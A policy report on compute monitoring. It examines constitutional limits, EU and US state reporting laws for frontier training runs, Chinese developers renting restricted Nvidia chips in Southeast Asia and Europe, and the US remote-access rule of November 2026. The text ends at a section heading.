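The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches by the government. In *Compute Monitoring* (Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, 2025), Lisa Lu argues that a law forcing providers to inspect encrypted customer data could violate the amendment.

The Fourth Amendment does not normally apply to private companies, so anyone who relies on it must first show that a provider is acting for the government. Lu compares this with cases about images of child sexual abuse. US law requires online platforms to report such images if they find them, but not to search for them. Several appeals courts have therefore held that platforms that search voluntarily are not government agents. A law that ordered compute providers to inspect training data would be different, because providers do not appear to inspect it for reasons of their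 own. Lu thinks the 2024 draft rule would have been acceptable on this point, since it required reports only on training that a provider knew about.

The customer must also have a reasonable expectation of privacy. Lu argues that encrypting data is like locking a container, and that the Supreme Court has become more protective of digital information. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), for example, it limited police access to records of a mobile phone's location. The legal scholar Orin Kerr instead compares encryption to writing in code or in a foreign language, which has never created a right to privacy. Courts have not settled the question for data in the cloud, and are divided on whether customers give up their privacy when they accept a provider's terms of service.

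Lu's second objection is based on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts have treated some computer code as speech, so an order to write software that breaks a provider's own encryption might force the provider to express something it rejects. Apple made this argument in 2016 when the FBI wanted help unlocking an iPhone, but the FBI got into the phone another way before the courts could decide. Lu also expects courts to review a requirement more strictly if it makes a provider judge whether a model could be used for hacking, because that is partly a matter of opinion.

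Lu accepts that these objections are much weaker against coarse usage data. In *Smith v. Maryland* (1979), the Supreme Court held that the numbers a person dials are not protected, because the caller gives them to the telephone company, which records them for its own business. By analogy, the amount of compute a customer buys and the logs of its use are probably unprotected. Lu also expects courts to allow a requirement to report when a training run took place and how much compute it used.

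That would cover most of what Heim and colleagues propose, except checks on the code or training data. It might not cover detailed power measurements. Lu discusses *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Supreme Court held that using a thermal camera on a house was a search. A data centre has less protection than a home, but a court might still object to a government probe that could reveal a model's design.

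Lu warns that compute monitoring becomes less useful as regulators receive less information. Coarse data would still be enough to find the 1.2e26 FLOP run across three providers, because the ledger needs only names, dates, chips and hours. The ledger would miss the run if regulators could not trace the three customer names to the same developer, and access to the training data might not solve that problem either.

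## Laws that make the developer report, whoever owns the chips

A developer that splits a training run among three cloud companies still knows how much compute the whole run took. The EU and three American states therefore require the developer to report, whoever owns the chips, so nobody has to add up the records of several compute providers. But regulators still depend on developers to come forward.

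### The EU's duty to notify

The EU's AI Act applies to the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. This is different from a compute provider. In an example from the European Commission's guidelines, company A has company B develop a model and then releases it, which makes A the provider. By the same reasoning, a developer that trained a model through four front companies and then released it would be the provider. The Act applies regardless of the provider's home country, but a provider based elsewhere must appoint a representative in the EU.

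The AI Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training used more than 1e25 FLOP. The provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. It must also notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold or learning that it will. Under the guidelines, developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. A rental contract could therefore help to prove when the two weeks began. For example, a company that books 65,000 H100s for three months to train one model could hardly claim that it didn't expect to pass the threshold.

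The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain the estimation method. The guidelines do not list the chips' owner or location among the notification's contents.

Rented chips count in full, because the Commission's formula starts from the number of chips a developer used. Work that looks like inference to a cloud company can count too. A developer that generates private training data with a model must include the operations for all of that data, even what it discards. This rule appears to cover the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. A developer that starts from existing weights must add the compute that went into them, so a model trained in four stages of 3.1e25 FLOP each has a total of about 1.2e26 FLOP.

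Developers may leave out safety tests, the training of auxiliary models that score a model's answers, and the training of the "parent" model in distillation, where a smaller model learns from a larger one. A developer could train a very large model, keep it in house and release only a small one distilled from it. The large model would still count as being on the EU market if the developer used it for internal processes essential to a product or service, but whether distillation is such a process is debatable.

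A company that continues training someone else's model becomes a provider itself if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, which took 3.8e25 FLOP to train, the threshold is about 1.3e25 FLOP. At 40% utilisation, 10,000 rented H100s would reach that threshold in 37 days.

The Commission has had enforcement powers over these companies only since 2 August 2026. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a sequence in which the Commission first requests documents and can then evaluate a model, order the provider to reduce risks or recall the model, and impose fines. The procedural rules for evaluations and fines entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

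Article 91 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission ask a model's provider for any additional information it needs to assess compliance (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 91 Power to Request Documentation and Information*). That could include the developer's copies of its cloud contracts and bills. An evaluation under Article 92 can go further. The law firm CMS noted that the draft procedural rules allowed the Commission to require access to source code, model weights and hosting infrastructure. But all these demands go to the model's provider, and neither article expressly lets the Commission demand records from a company that only rented out the chips.

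### Three American state laws

California passed its law first, and New York and Illinois copied most of its definitions. The table compares them with the AI Act.

| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered party | Whoever develops a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market | Whoever trains a model above the threshold, or starts to | As in California, if the model has a link to New York | As in California |
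| Threshold | 1e25 FLOP | 1e26 operations | 1e26 operations | 1e26 operations |
| Report when a run passes the threshold | Within two weeks | None | None | None |
| In force | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, audits from 2028 |
| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

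California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) defines a "frontier developer" as anyone who trains a model above the compute threshold. Compute used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning counts toward that threshold. None of the three laws mentions who owns the chips, so training on rented chips counts too.

None of these laws requires a developer to report that a training run has passed 1e26 operations. In California, the first document a frontier developer must publish is a transparency report when it releases the model. The report covers details such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but not training compute. A small developer that never releases its model doesn't have to publish this report, though it must still report serious safety incidents.

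Most of the stricter duties apply to "large" frontier developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year, counting companies under common control. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. In all three states, only large developers face the fines in the table.

New York's law first defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. Before the law took effect, an amendment replaced this spending test with the revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes. The spending test would have covered a young company with little revenue and a huge cloud bill.

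New York and Illinois laws, unlike California's, create a public list of large developers. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state until it has filed a disclosure statement. The statement must give the developer's name and trading names, its offices, its contact persons and, for a private company, everyone who owns at least 5% of it. Identity checks at cloud companies often use a 25% threshold, so a company that files would have to disclose smaller owners to New York than it would under those checks. A company that fails to file when required faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, which is about the cost of renting 65,000 H100s for eleven seconds at $5 per chip-hour.

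The three laws also differ in how they treat front companies. In New York and Illinois, a "person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", so four front companies that train one model in stages could count as one developer. California's SB 53 has no such definition, so a court might have to decide whether the party behind the companies had "trained" the model.

None of the three laws gives an agency express power to demand a compute provider's records. An attorney general who had sued a developer could presumably subpoena those records. The new office that runs New York's law may consider further reporting requirements, and it could perhaps make developers name their compute providers. Extending the requirements to the providers would be harder to justify, because the rest of the law covers only developers.

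### Two texts that also covered the chips

Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set separate reporting duties for developers and for those who held the chips. Developers of the most powerful models were to report on their training, who owned the weights and the results of safety tests. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster was to report its existence, location and total computing power.

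The initial reporting threshold for a cluster was 1e20 operations per second, counting machines in one data centre connected by network links above 100 gigabits per second. That is about 101,000 H100s using 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many using 8-bit. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster reaches 1e26 FLOP in 29 days.

The cluster reports would have listed sites but not the customers using them. A cloud company that owned a cluster clearly possessed it, but it was less clear whether a tenant with a year's lease had "acquired" it. Officials could still have compared the cluster reports with the developers' reports. If a site had enough chips for several frontier runs and no developer had declared one there, they would have known to ask about that site. BIS proposed detailed rules for both kinds of report in September 2024 but had not finalized them when President Trump revoked the order in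 January 2025.

California's SB 1047 came closer to identifying the customer. It used the same limit of 1e20 operations per second for a cluster. Whenever a customer used enough computing to train a model covered by the bill, the cluster's operator would have had to:

- obtain the customer's identity, contact details, means of payment and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model
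- log the internet addresses from which the customer managed the machines
- keep records of these checks for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's work promptly.

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 1e26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Unlike the 2024 federal draft rule for cloud companies, it applied to American customers as well as foreign ones. A developer could still have used several operators and stayed below the limit at each.

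Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. SB 53, which he signed a year later, dropped all of that bill's duties on cluster operators. The only cluster it mentions is CalCompute, a planned public cloud for researchers and others.

### A run that nobody reports

Suppose Tarnbrook, a start-up in San Francisco, has $1 billion from investors and $20 million in yearly revenue. It owns no chips, so in January 2027 it rents 65,000 H100s from an American cloud company for 90 days and trains a model with 2e26 FLOP, spending about $700 million. It plans to sell the model in the United States and the EU. It notifies nobody, and in May it releases the model without publishing any of the required documents.

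| Text | Tarnbrook's position | The cloud company's duty |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In breach two weeks after it knew that the run would exceed 1e25 FLOP | None |
| California SB 53 | No breach during training; in breach on release, but too small for a fine | None |
| New York and Illinois | As in California, if it releases the model there | None |
| Executive Order 14110, if it had remained in force | In breach for not reporting the training | Report the cluster, but not the customer |
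| SB 1047, if it had become law | In breach for training without a written safety plan | Identify Tarnbrook, assess its purpose and keep the records |

Tarnbrook's largest legal risk is in Europe, but even there the maximum fine would be €15 million, a few per cent of what it spent on chips. In the three states, it counts as a frontier developer, but its revenue is too low for it to count as a large one. It would have qualified as a large developer several times over under New York's original test.

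Tarnbrook's staff and investors would know about the run. The cloud company would almost certainly know too, because it has the name on the contract, the number of chips and the dates, and could recognise the work as training. The EU and state laws do not require it to tell a regulator.

A regulator could also find out from an employee. SB 53 protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, whatever the company's revenue, and a separate California law gives other employees some protection. But a start-up may have few people in these risk jobs, and there would be no breach of SB 53 to report during training.

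After the release, the model's abilities might reveal the size of the training run. The EU's scientific panel, a group of independent experts, can alert the Commission to a model that may pose systemic risks. Companies that build products on the model can also complain. The Commission could then ask Tarnbrook for its training records and cloud bills and classify the model itself. Tarnbrook might also publicize the size of the run to attract customers. All of this could come months after training ended, and most of these clues would never appear if Tarnbrook kept the model to itself.

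### Self-declaration and audits

There are still good reasons to put the duty on the developer. The developer decides what to train and can test the model, change it or stop the run, while a cloud company can do little more than cut off a customer. The developer also has much better figures, because it knows its own utilisation and an outsider has to guess. The duty also covers developers that train on their own chips, such as Google, and those that rent from a foreign company outside a regulator's reach.

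These advantages depend on developers declaring their runs honestly. Developers that intend to follow the rules are the most likely to declare, and a regulator with no other source cannot tell a company that has nothing to report from one that is hiding something. Tax authorities reduce the same problem by having employers, as well as workers, report wages. None of the four laws requires a similar separate report from cloud companies.

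Illinois has gone furthest towards checking what developers declare. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law requires an annual independent audit, which Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) singles out as the main step beyond California's and New York's laws. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) similarly describes a move from self-reported compliance to outside verification. The audits start in 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

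The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate engrossed, sets out how an audit would work, though the final Act may differ in detail. A large developer hires an auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and take no copies. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted version of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

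The audit covers the developer's safety framework and published reports but does not expressly include a count of training compute. An auditor could reasonably ask for one to identify the developer's frontier models, since the framework must apply to all of them. A thorough auditor would compare the developer's job logs with its cloud invoices and ask each compute provider to confirm the totals, much as financial auditors ask banks to confirm a client's balance. However, the bill does not require providers to answer.

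Such an audit could expose a run that OpenAI or Anthropic had failed to declare, but not one by Tarnbrook, which is too small to need an auditor. A regulator would first have to learn that Tarnbrook was training a large model, and the earliest record of that outside Tarnbrook is the cloud company's contract.

California's SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the law's definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. The department must consider, among other things, whether someone other than the developer can verify who is covered. A test based on spending, like the one New York dropped, would meet this criterion fairly well for rented chips, because the cloud company's accounts also record every payment.

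## Chinese developers renting Nvidia chips outside China

The reporting laws in Europe and the American states do little about a developer in Shanghai that trains on chips in Jakarta and sells its model mainly in China. Since 2022, the United States has tried to limit such developers by barring exports of Nvidia's best chips to China. But until 19 November 2026, the restrictions generally covered shipments and not remote use, so Chinese companies could rent the barred chips in other countries. Infobae's *El laboratorio chino Moonshot buscó alquilar en Europa chips de Nvidia* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a non-Chinese neocloud buys the chips and a Chinese company pays to use them.

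Renting chips outside China differs from smuggling them into China without a licence, because rented chips stay where the exporter sent them. Press reports sometimes confuse the two. PC Gamer, for instance, wrote that Nvidia chips "made their way to China", although the chips had gone to Indonesia and stayed there.

### INF Tech in Jakarta

Those chips belong to the best-documented rental, which the Wall Street Journal traced in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* summarises the chain:

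1. Nvidia sold the chips to Aivres, a Californian company that builds AI servers.
2. Aivres sold 32 racks of GB200 chips to the Indonesian telecommunications company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 chips, which makes 2,304 in all.
3. Indosat installed the racks at its site in Jakarta by October 2025.
4. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health care, signed the contract to use them.

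According to the Journal's sources, Aivres first found INF Tech as a customer, and Indosat bought the racks only once the contract was in place. Aivres therefore knew the tenant before it made the sale, whereas a server maker would normally know little about who ends up using its machines.

Aivres and INF Tech are each linked to another organisation that may matter. Inspur, a Chinese server maker that the US government blacklisted in 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company, according to PC Gamer. Aivres itself is American and can trade as long as it follows US export rules. INF Tech's founder, Qi Yuan, heads the AI institute at Fudan University in Shanghai, and university representatives reportedly took part in the negotiations. If Fudan's researchers decided what to train and kept the weights, the university would be the developer, even though only INF Tech signed the contract.

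None of the companies has disputed the main facts. Nvidia said its compliance staff had cleared its partners before they received any chips. INF Tech said it does no military research and complies with US export controls. Indosat's chief executive, Vikram Sinha, did not confirm the customer's name but said American and Chinese customers are subject to the same regulations. Lawyers told the Journal that the deal was legal, and neither INF Tech nor Fudan was on the Entity List.

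How INF Tech has used the chips is not public. A GB200 chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100, so at 40% utilisation the racks could perform about 1.8e25 FLOP in 90 days. That would exceed the EU's threshold, but reaching 1e26 FLOP would take nearly 17 months.

A location check would have placed these chips in Jakarta, where Indosat said they were. Indosat's contract was the useful record because it named INF Tech before the machines arrived. If Indosat had been required to report large foreign customers, officials could have known of the arrangement months before the Journal did. The 2024 US draft rule would not have covered Indosat, because it is a foreign company with its own chips.

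### ByteDance and Alibaba in Southeast Asia

Chinese institutions were renting restricted chips well before INF Tech, at first on a small scale. Reuters reviewed more than 50 public tender documents in 2024 and found at least 11 Chinese entities that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to OODAloop's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud and its rivals* (2024). Shenzhen University, for example, paid about $28,000 for an Amazon cloud account with Nvidia A100 and H100 chips. At $5 per chip-hour, that would rent eight chips for about a month. The university got the account through an intermediary, Yunda Technology, so Amazon's customer records may have listed only Yunda. The university's name became public because it had published the tender.

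The Irish Times' *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a reprint from the Financial Times, cites two people with direct knowledge who said that Alibaba and ByteDance, among the largest Chinese technology companies, were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centres by late 2025. They had seen a steady increase in offshore training since April 2025, when the US government moved to restrict the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China. Chinese companies typically leased capacity in data centres that non-Chinese companies owned and ran. Alibaba and ByteDance did not reply to the newspaper, and its report does not link any particular model to a site or provider. The insiders' allegation is credible, but outsiders could not check it against a record.

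Chinese companies are not allowed to take private data out of the country, so training that adapts a model to a Chinese client's own data has to happen in China. DeepSeek, another leading Chinese developer, reportedly trains its models in China on Nvidia chips it bought before the export bans.

In March 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that ByteDance was working with Aolani Cloud, a Southeast Asian company, to install about 500 Blackwell systems in Malaysia, containing roughly 36,000 chips. Aolani would buy the systems from Aivres, which also supplied Indosat, and the hardware could cost more than $2.5 billion if the plan went through. Reuters' *ByteDance Got Around Block on Nvidia Blackwell Chips* (2026) identifies the chip as both the B200 and the newer B300. With either chip, the cluster would match around 90,000 H100s and could reach 1e26 FLOP in about a month.

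A provider's network records may contain little evidence of training when customers carry their data by hand. According to the Wall Street Journal, Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of training data, built AI models in data centres there, and planned to carry the models home. The Malaysian government said it was verifying the matter (Fortune, 2025). The method is practical because the training text for a model like Llama 3.1 405B takes up about 62 terabytes, which fits on a few large drives, and the finished weights fit on one. The data centre's visitor log would have been a better source than the provider's network records, which would have shown no unusually large transfers to China.

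### Megaspeed, Alibaba and the matching orders

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia hardware and placed it in data centres around Southeast Asia. The Standard's *Megaspeed's $13 billion in AI computing deals* lists the main transactions in internal documents that Reuters obtained. The documents contain 110 entries from 2024 and 2025, worth about $13.3 billion, though that sum counts some money more than once because it includes deposits, loans and amendments.

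The documents suggest a chain much like INF Tech's. Aivres sold servers to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary. Speedmatrix or Megaspeed arranged space with data-centre operators, including a seven-year deal with the Malaysian company YTL for 96 megawatts. The most prominent customer was Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company that belongs to Alibaba.

Two of Apex's agreements match particular hardware purchases closely enough to suggest that Megaspeed bought the machines for Alibaba's unit.

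| Apex's agreement | Speedmatrix's order from Aivres | How they match |
|---|---|---|
| 2,248 computing modules, $445 million | 2,248 servers with Nvidia H200 chips, $547 million | The same number of machines |
| 44,820 petaflops of added capacity, $1.1 billion | 249 GB300 computing modules, $804 million | 249 × 180 = 44,820 |

The second match depends on what a "module" is. Each one costs $3.2 million, about as much as a full rack of 72 chips, which has a peak speed of 180 petaflops (1.8e17 operations per second) in 16-bit arithmetic. If each module is such a rack, their combined peak speed is exactly the capacity in Apex's agreement. At 40% utilisation, they would take about 65 days to reach 1e26 FLOP.

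Alibaba's unit also seems to have paid for much of the hardware in advance. The documents record refundable deposits of $2.12 billion for 615 systems and $1.52 billion for 440, or about $3.45 million per system, again roughly the price of a rack. The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* adds that Speedmatrix pledged IT equipment to Apex as security in June 2024. Speedmatrix would still count as the chip owner, but if it broke the contract, Alibaba's unit would have a claim on the machines.

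This is strong evidence of a commercial relationship but much weaker evidence of who trained which models. Reuters could not establish which deals the parties completed or who ultimately used all the equipment. Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell’s $3.6 billion deals* notes that the documents do not show whether Chinese companies logged in remotely or whether any hardware went to China. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a YTL site in Johor. YTL called reports that its data centres had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers "completely untrue" and said it supplied space, power, cooling and connections.

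The US government suspects Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. American officials visited a Speedmatrix data centre in September 2024 and found some of the chips still in their boxes, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國？*, a summary of New York Times reporting. This made them suspicious, but it didn't prove diversion, since new equipment often waits for installation. On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies on the Entity List because of the risk of diversion, though a listing is not a finding of guilt. Business Today's *Megaspeed recorded $13.3 billion in Nvidia chip deals with Alibaba unit, others* also cites reports of a US criminal investigation and of restricted chips at a Shanghai data centre with links to Megaspeed. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and has hired an American law firm to count its GPUs. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted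 chips in violation of US restrictions.

Nvidia said in 2025 that it had checked Megaspeed and found a Singapore headquarters, no Chinese shareholders and no evidence of smuggling. Even if these findings were correct, they would not have revealed Alibaba's role, because Alibaba appears in the documents as a customer and lender, not a shareholder. Megaspeed's ownership is also unclear. According to The Business Times, reporters who visited the registered address of its parent company, Swiftdata, found what seemed to be an interior design firm, whose co-founder said he had never heard of Swiftdata.

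Outsiders built the case from corporate filings, leaked documents and trade data, which show Nvidia parts arriving at Speedmatrix as late as November 2025. Trade data don't show who uses the parts after they are imported. The pledge of June 2024 was more informative because it named Alibaba's unit, but it drew public attention only in May 2026, when Culper Research, an investment firm betting against Nvidia's shares, highlighted it. A Malaysian official who had searched the company records for lenders could have found the link much earlier, but would still have needed Speedmatrix's log-in and usage records to find out whether Alibaba trained a model.

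### Moonshot AI in Thailand, Europe and China

Three reports about Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, differ in how much they prove and in whether the conduct they describe would have been illegal.

*White House accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* (Hamit, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300 chips and had used similar hardware in Thailand, possibly for training. In Infobae's account, he alleged that Moonshot used the acquired servers themselves in Thailand. The difference matters legally because buying the servers could have broken export rules, while renting similar ones was generally allowed. Moonshot did not comment at the time. Hamit names no seller, provider or data centre, so nobody outside the government can test the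 claim, which may have come from intelligence, a supplier or an informant. If Moonshot did rent in Thailand, the provider would have had a contract and payment records from the first day.

In the second report, CNBC's sources said in November that Moonshot had tried to rent Blackwell chips in European data centres. One source mentioned clusters of 8,000 chips or more. Two said Moonshot mainly wanted to run its models for users, and a third knew of interest in training as well. None of the sources said Moonshot had signed a deal. The proposed terms included an upfront payment 30% to 50% higher than a non-Chinese customer would make, because providers and their lenders feared that a future ban would cut the contract short. Negotiations leave no trace on a chip, so the only possible early warning would have been a provider reporting the request.

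In the third case, the chips may have been in China. Moonshot signed a contract in August to rent 32 Super Micro servers with Nvidia's B300 chips, according to filings with Beijing regulators that Bloomberg found. Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia’s China Spy Fallout Deepens* reports that the filings valued the servers at $64.8 million and listed their location as China. Bringing them there without a licence would have broken US rules, whoever rented them. Moonshot disputed the filings' accuracy, and they no longer mentioned the company after Bloomberg asked about them. A working location check could have detected the violation as soon as a chip responded from China.

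### How much capacity Chinese developers rent

Nobody has published a reliable total for how much computing power Chinese developers rent abroad, and the best estimates rely more on assumptions than on contracts. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, calculates that renting even a modest share of American cloud capacity could add more than 60% to China's AI computing power. This figure is hypothetical because the cloud companies do not disclose how much they rent to Chinese customers.

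Aqib Zakaria of the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated China's total computing capacity at about 2.7 million H100 equivalents, based on chip shipments, smuggling reports, domestic production and estimated access to Western clouds. A colleague then estimated that China's AI companies need 2.8 million. ChinaTalk concedes that the second estimate involved a lot of guesswork and that both figures could be wrong in ways that cancel out, so their close agreement is limited evidence that either is right.

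Combining these figures gives a crude upper estimate: if rentals add 60% to what Chinese companies hold themselves, they make up three eighths of the total, or about 1 million of 2.7 million H100 equivalents. The deals reported for INF Tech, ByteDance and Apex give a lower estimate of 0.2 to 0.35 million, depending on how far Apex's agreements overlap and assuming that every supplier delivered. A plausible range is therefore about 0.2 million to 1 million H100 equivalents, or 7% to 37% of China's total. The lower end leaves out deals that journalists haven't found, and the upper end depends on King's assumption about the cloud companies. Even the lower end is several times the 32,500 H100s needed for a run of 1e26 FLOP in 90 days.

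### What host countries do

Malaysia has the most detailed plans, but also a lot of investment to lose. Data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2% of the investment it approved in the first nine months of 2026, according to The Straits Times' ‘Sudden chill amid a boom’. Since July 2025, companies have needed a permit to export high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia or ship them through it.

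On 12 November 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, announced that a law would require data centres to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. The government also wants to know who operates each site and which large cloud companies are behind it, according to The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure*. Malaysia had approved 117 data-centre projects, and 55 were running. The requirement to disclose GPUs would cover only those subject to US export controls, and the government expects to bring the bill to parliament in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule*.

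Import figures and power readings could help expose smuggling. If a company imports 10,000 GPUs and its site draws hardly any power a year later, the chips may no longer be there. But power is a poor way to count chips, as Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia plans new law using data center power consumption* points out. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, so ten megawatts could supply about 14,000 H100s or 10,000 B200s, and the B200s would do roughly 60% more computing in total. Chips also often draw less than their rating, and cooling and other equipment use power too. Tom's Hardware argues that Malaysia would need physical inventories or a way to track each processor. The minister did not say whether operators would have to give serial numbers.

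Neither figure shows who rents the chips. Johari mainly worried that companies would import chips and re-export them. *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports him saying that if Speedmatrix bought GPUs for its own data centres, he could not see what law would justify an investigation. By that standard, renting a Malaysian cluster to a developer in Hangzhou counts as domestic use.

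After the US restricted remote access, the ministry also began to gather information on customers. It did not yet have details of operators' customers in China. An analyst at MBSB Research thought this was understandable because operators had never had to disclose their customers and most had signed confidentiality agreements. Operators that supply only space and power may not know who uses the chips. For Malaysia to identify the developer, the new law would have to cover the company that rents out the chips, which in Johor may be a tenant like Speedmatrix rather than the building's owner.

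Other hosts have taken less public action. Singapore's police confirmed in October 2025 that they were investigating Megaspeed for suspected breaches of Singaporean law. Nvidia has told cloud companies to sell no more than 49% of their capacity to Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*. That cap would barely restrict a single developer. A provider with 100,000 H100s could rent 49,000 of them to one Chinese company, which could use them to reach 1e26 FLOP in 60 days.

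### Should the United States allow these rentals?

One argument for allowing these rentals is that they keep Chinese developers dependent on American chips. Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips for training, but increasingly use domestic ones to run finished models, and Huawei has engineers stationed at DeepSeek. If Chinese developers could not rent Nvidia chips, they would have more reason to help Huawei improve its own. Nvidia similarly argues that America cannot win the AI race if the world's infrastructure depends on foreign chips. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American policy institute, suggests that the US government may have deliberately left cloud access open to watch what Chinese technology companies do, protect American market share and preserve leverage for later.

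Opponents stress that Beijing can compel any Chinese company to cooperate with the state, including one with no military business today. Military applications also don't necessarily require a large training run, so limits on training compute could miss them. The competitive risk is easier to quantify. If King's scenario is right, rentals add more than 50% to the computing power Chinese developers have at home, which undoes a good part of what the export controls achieve.

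It is unclear how much Washington can see of what Chinese tenants do, especially when the provider is a foreign company such as Aolani or Speedmatrix. The US government investigated Megaspeed for about two years before blacklisting it, and even the leaked contracts did not establish who had used the chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* therefore argues that the United States needs customer checks at cloud companies even if it does not want to stop the rentals. The argument that rentals let Washington monitor Chinese developers thus supports allowing them with reporting, but only weakly supports leaving them as they were.

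There is better evidence that the United States can influence the countries that host these chips. The day after it blacklisted Megaspeed, Malaysia said it would advise every data centre in the country not to host or serve the seven listed companies. But such pressure cannot stop training that a tenant has already finished.

The commercial argument has weakened somewhat. Apex's deposits suggest that Chinese demand paid for a lot of Nvidia hardware. However, analysts at Kenanga, a Malaysian investment bank, expect demand for the country's data centres to remain strong and to shift towards American customers, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia's data centres towards American giants*. If so, Nvidia may lose few sales in Malaysia. The Chinese government seems to regard dependence on Nvidia as a risk, since it has blocked imports of the H200 even though the US now allows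 them. Chinese developers still want the chips, and renting them abroad lets developers use Nvidia's hardware now while China's own chip industry grows as a fallback.

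## The US remote-access rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US export-control agency, long advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export. The law firm Wiley, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), traces this position to an advisory opinion of January 2009, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014. BIS reasoned that a provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", a passage quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A company in Shanghai therefore needed a licence to buy an H100 chip but not to rent one in Kuala Lumpur. That changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. This interim final rule binds companies at once, although BIS may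 revise it after considering comments due by 19 January 2027.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had tried a broader approach in January 2025 with its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to send advanced chips to any country. Companies could have avoided repeated applications by qualifying for one of two data-centre authorisations, a universal one for building around the world and a national one for specified locations. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), BIS designed these knowing that different parties may own the data centre, guard it, own the chips, protect the computer systems and use the computing. In its answers to common questions, BIS said that the chips' owner should apply. This made one party clearly responsible,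 though the owner may be a finance company that knows little about the work done on them.

In May 2025, BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and instead published guidance, which Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* summarises. Suppliers were to treat it as a warning sign if a cloud company would use their chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS was concerned that such models might be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. A foreign company that trained a model with these potential uses could be added to the Entity List. The warning also applied to commercial training, but it was not a ban. A cloud company could apparently still rent thousands of chips to a Chinese start-up that developed AI for banks, although its chip supplier had reason to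 ask questions first.

One rule already dealt with remote users. For certain chip sales to China, a January notice in the Federal Register (2026) required the recipient to screen its customers and prevent unauthorised remote access. A cloud company in Malaysia did not have to meet these conditions, because it needed no US licence for its chips.

### How section 744.24 works

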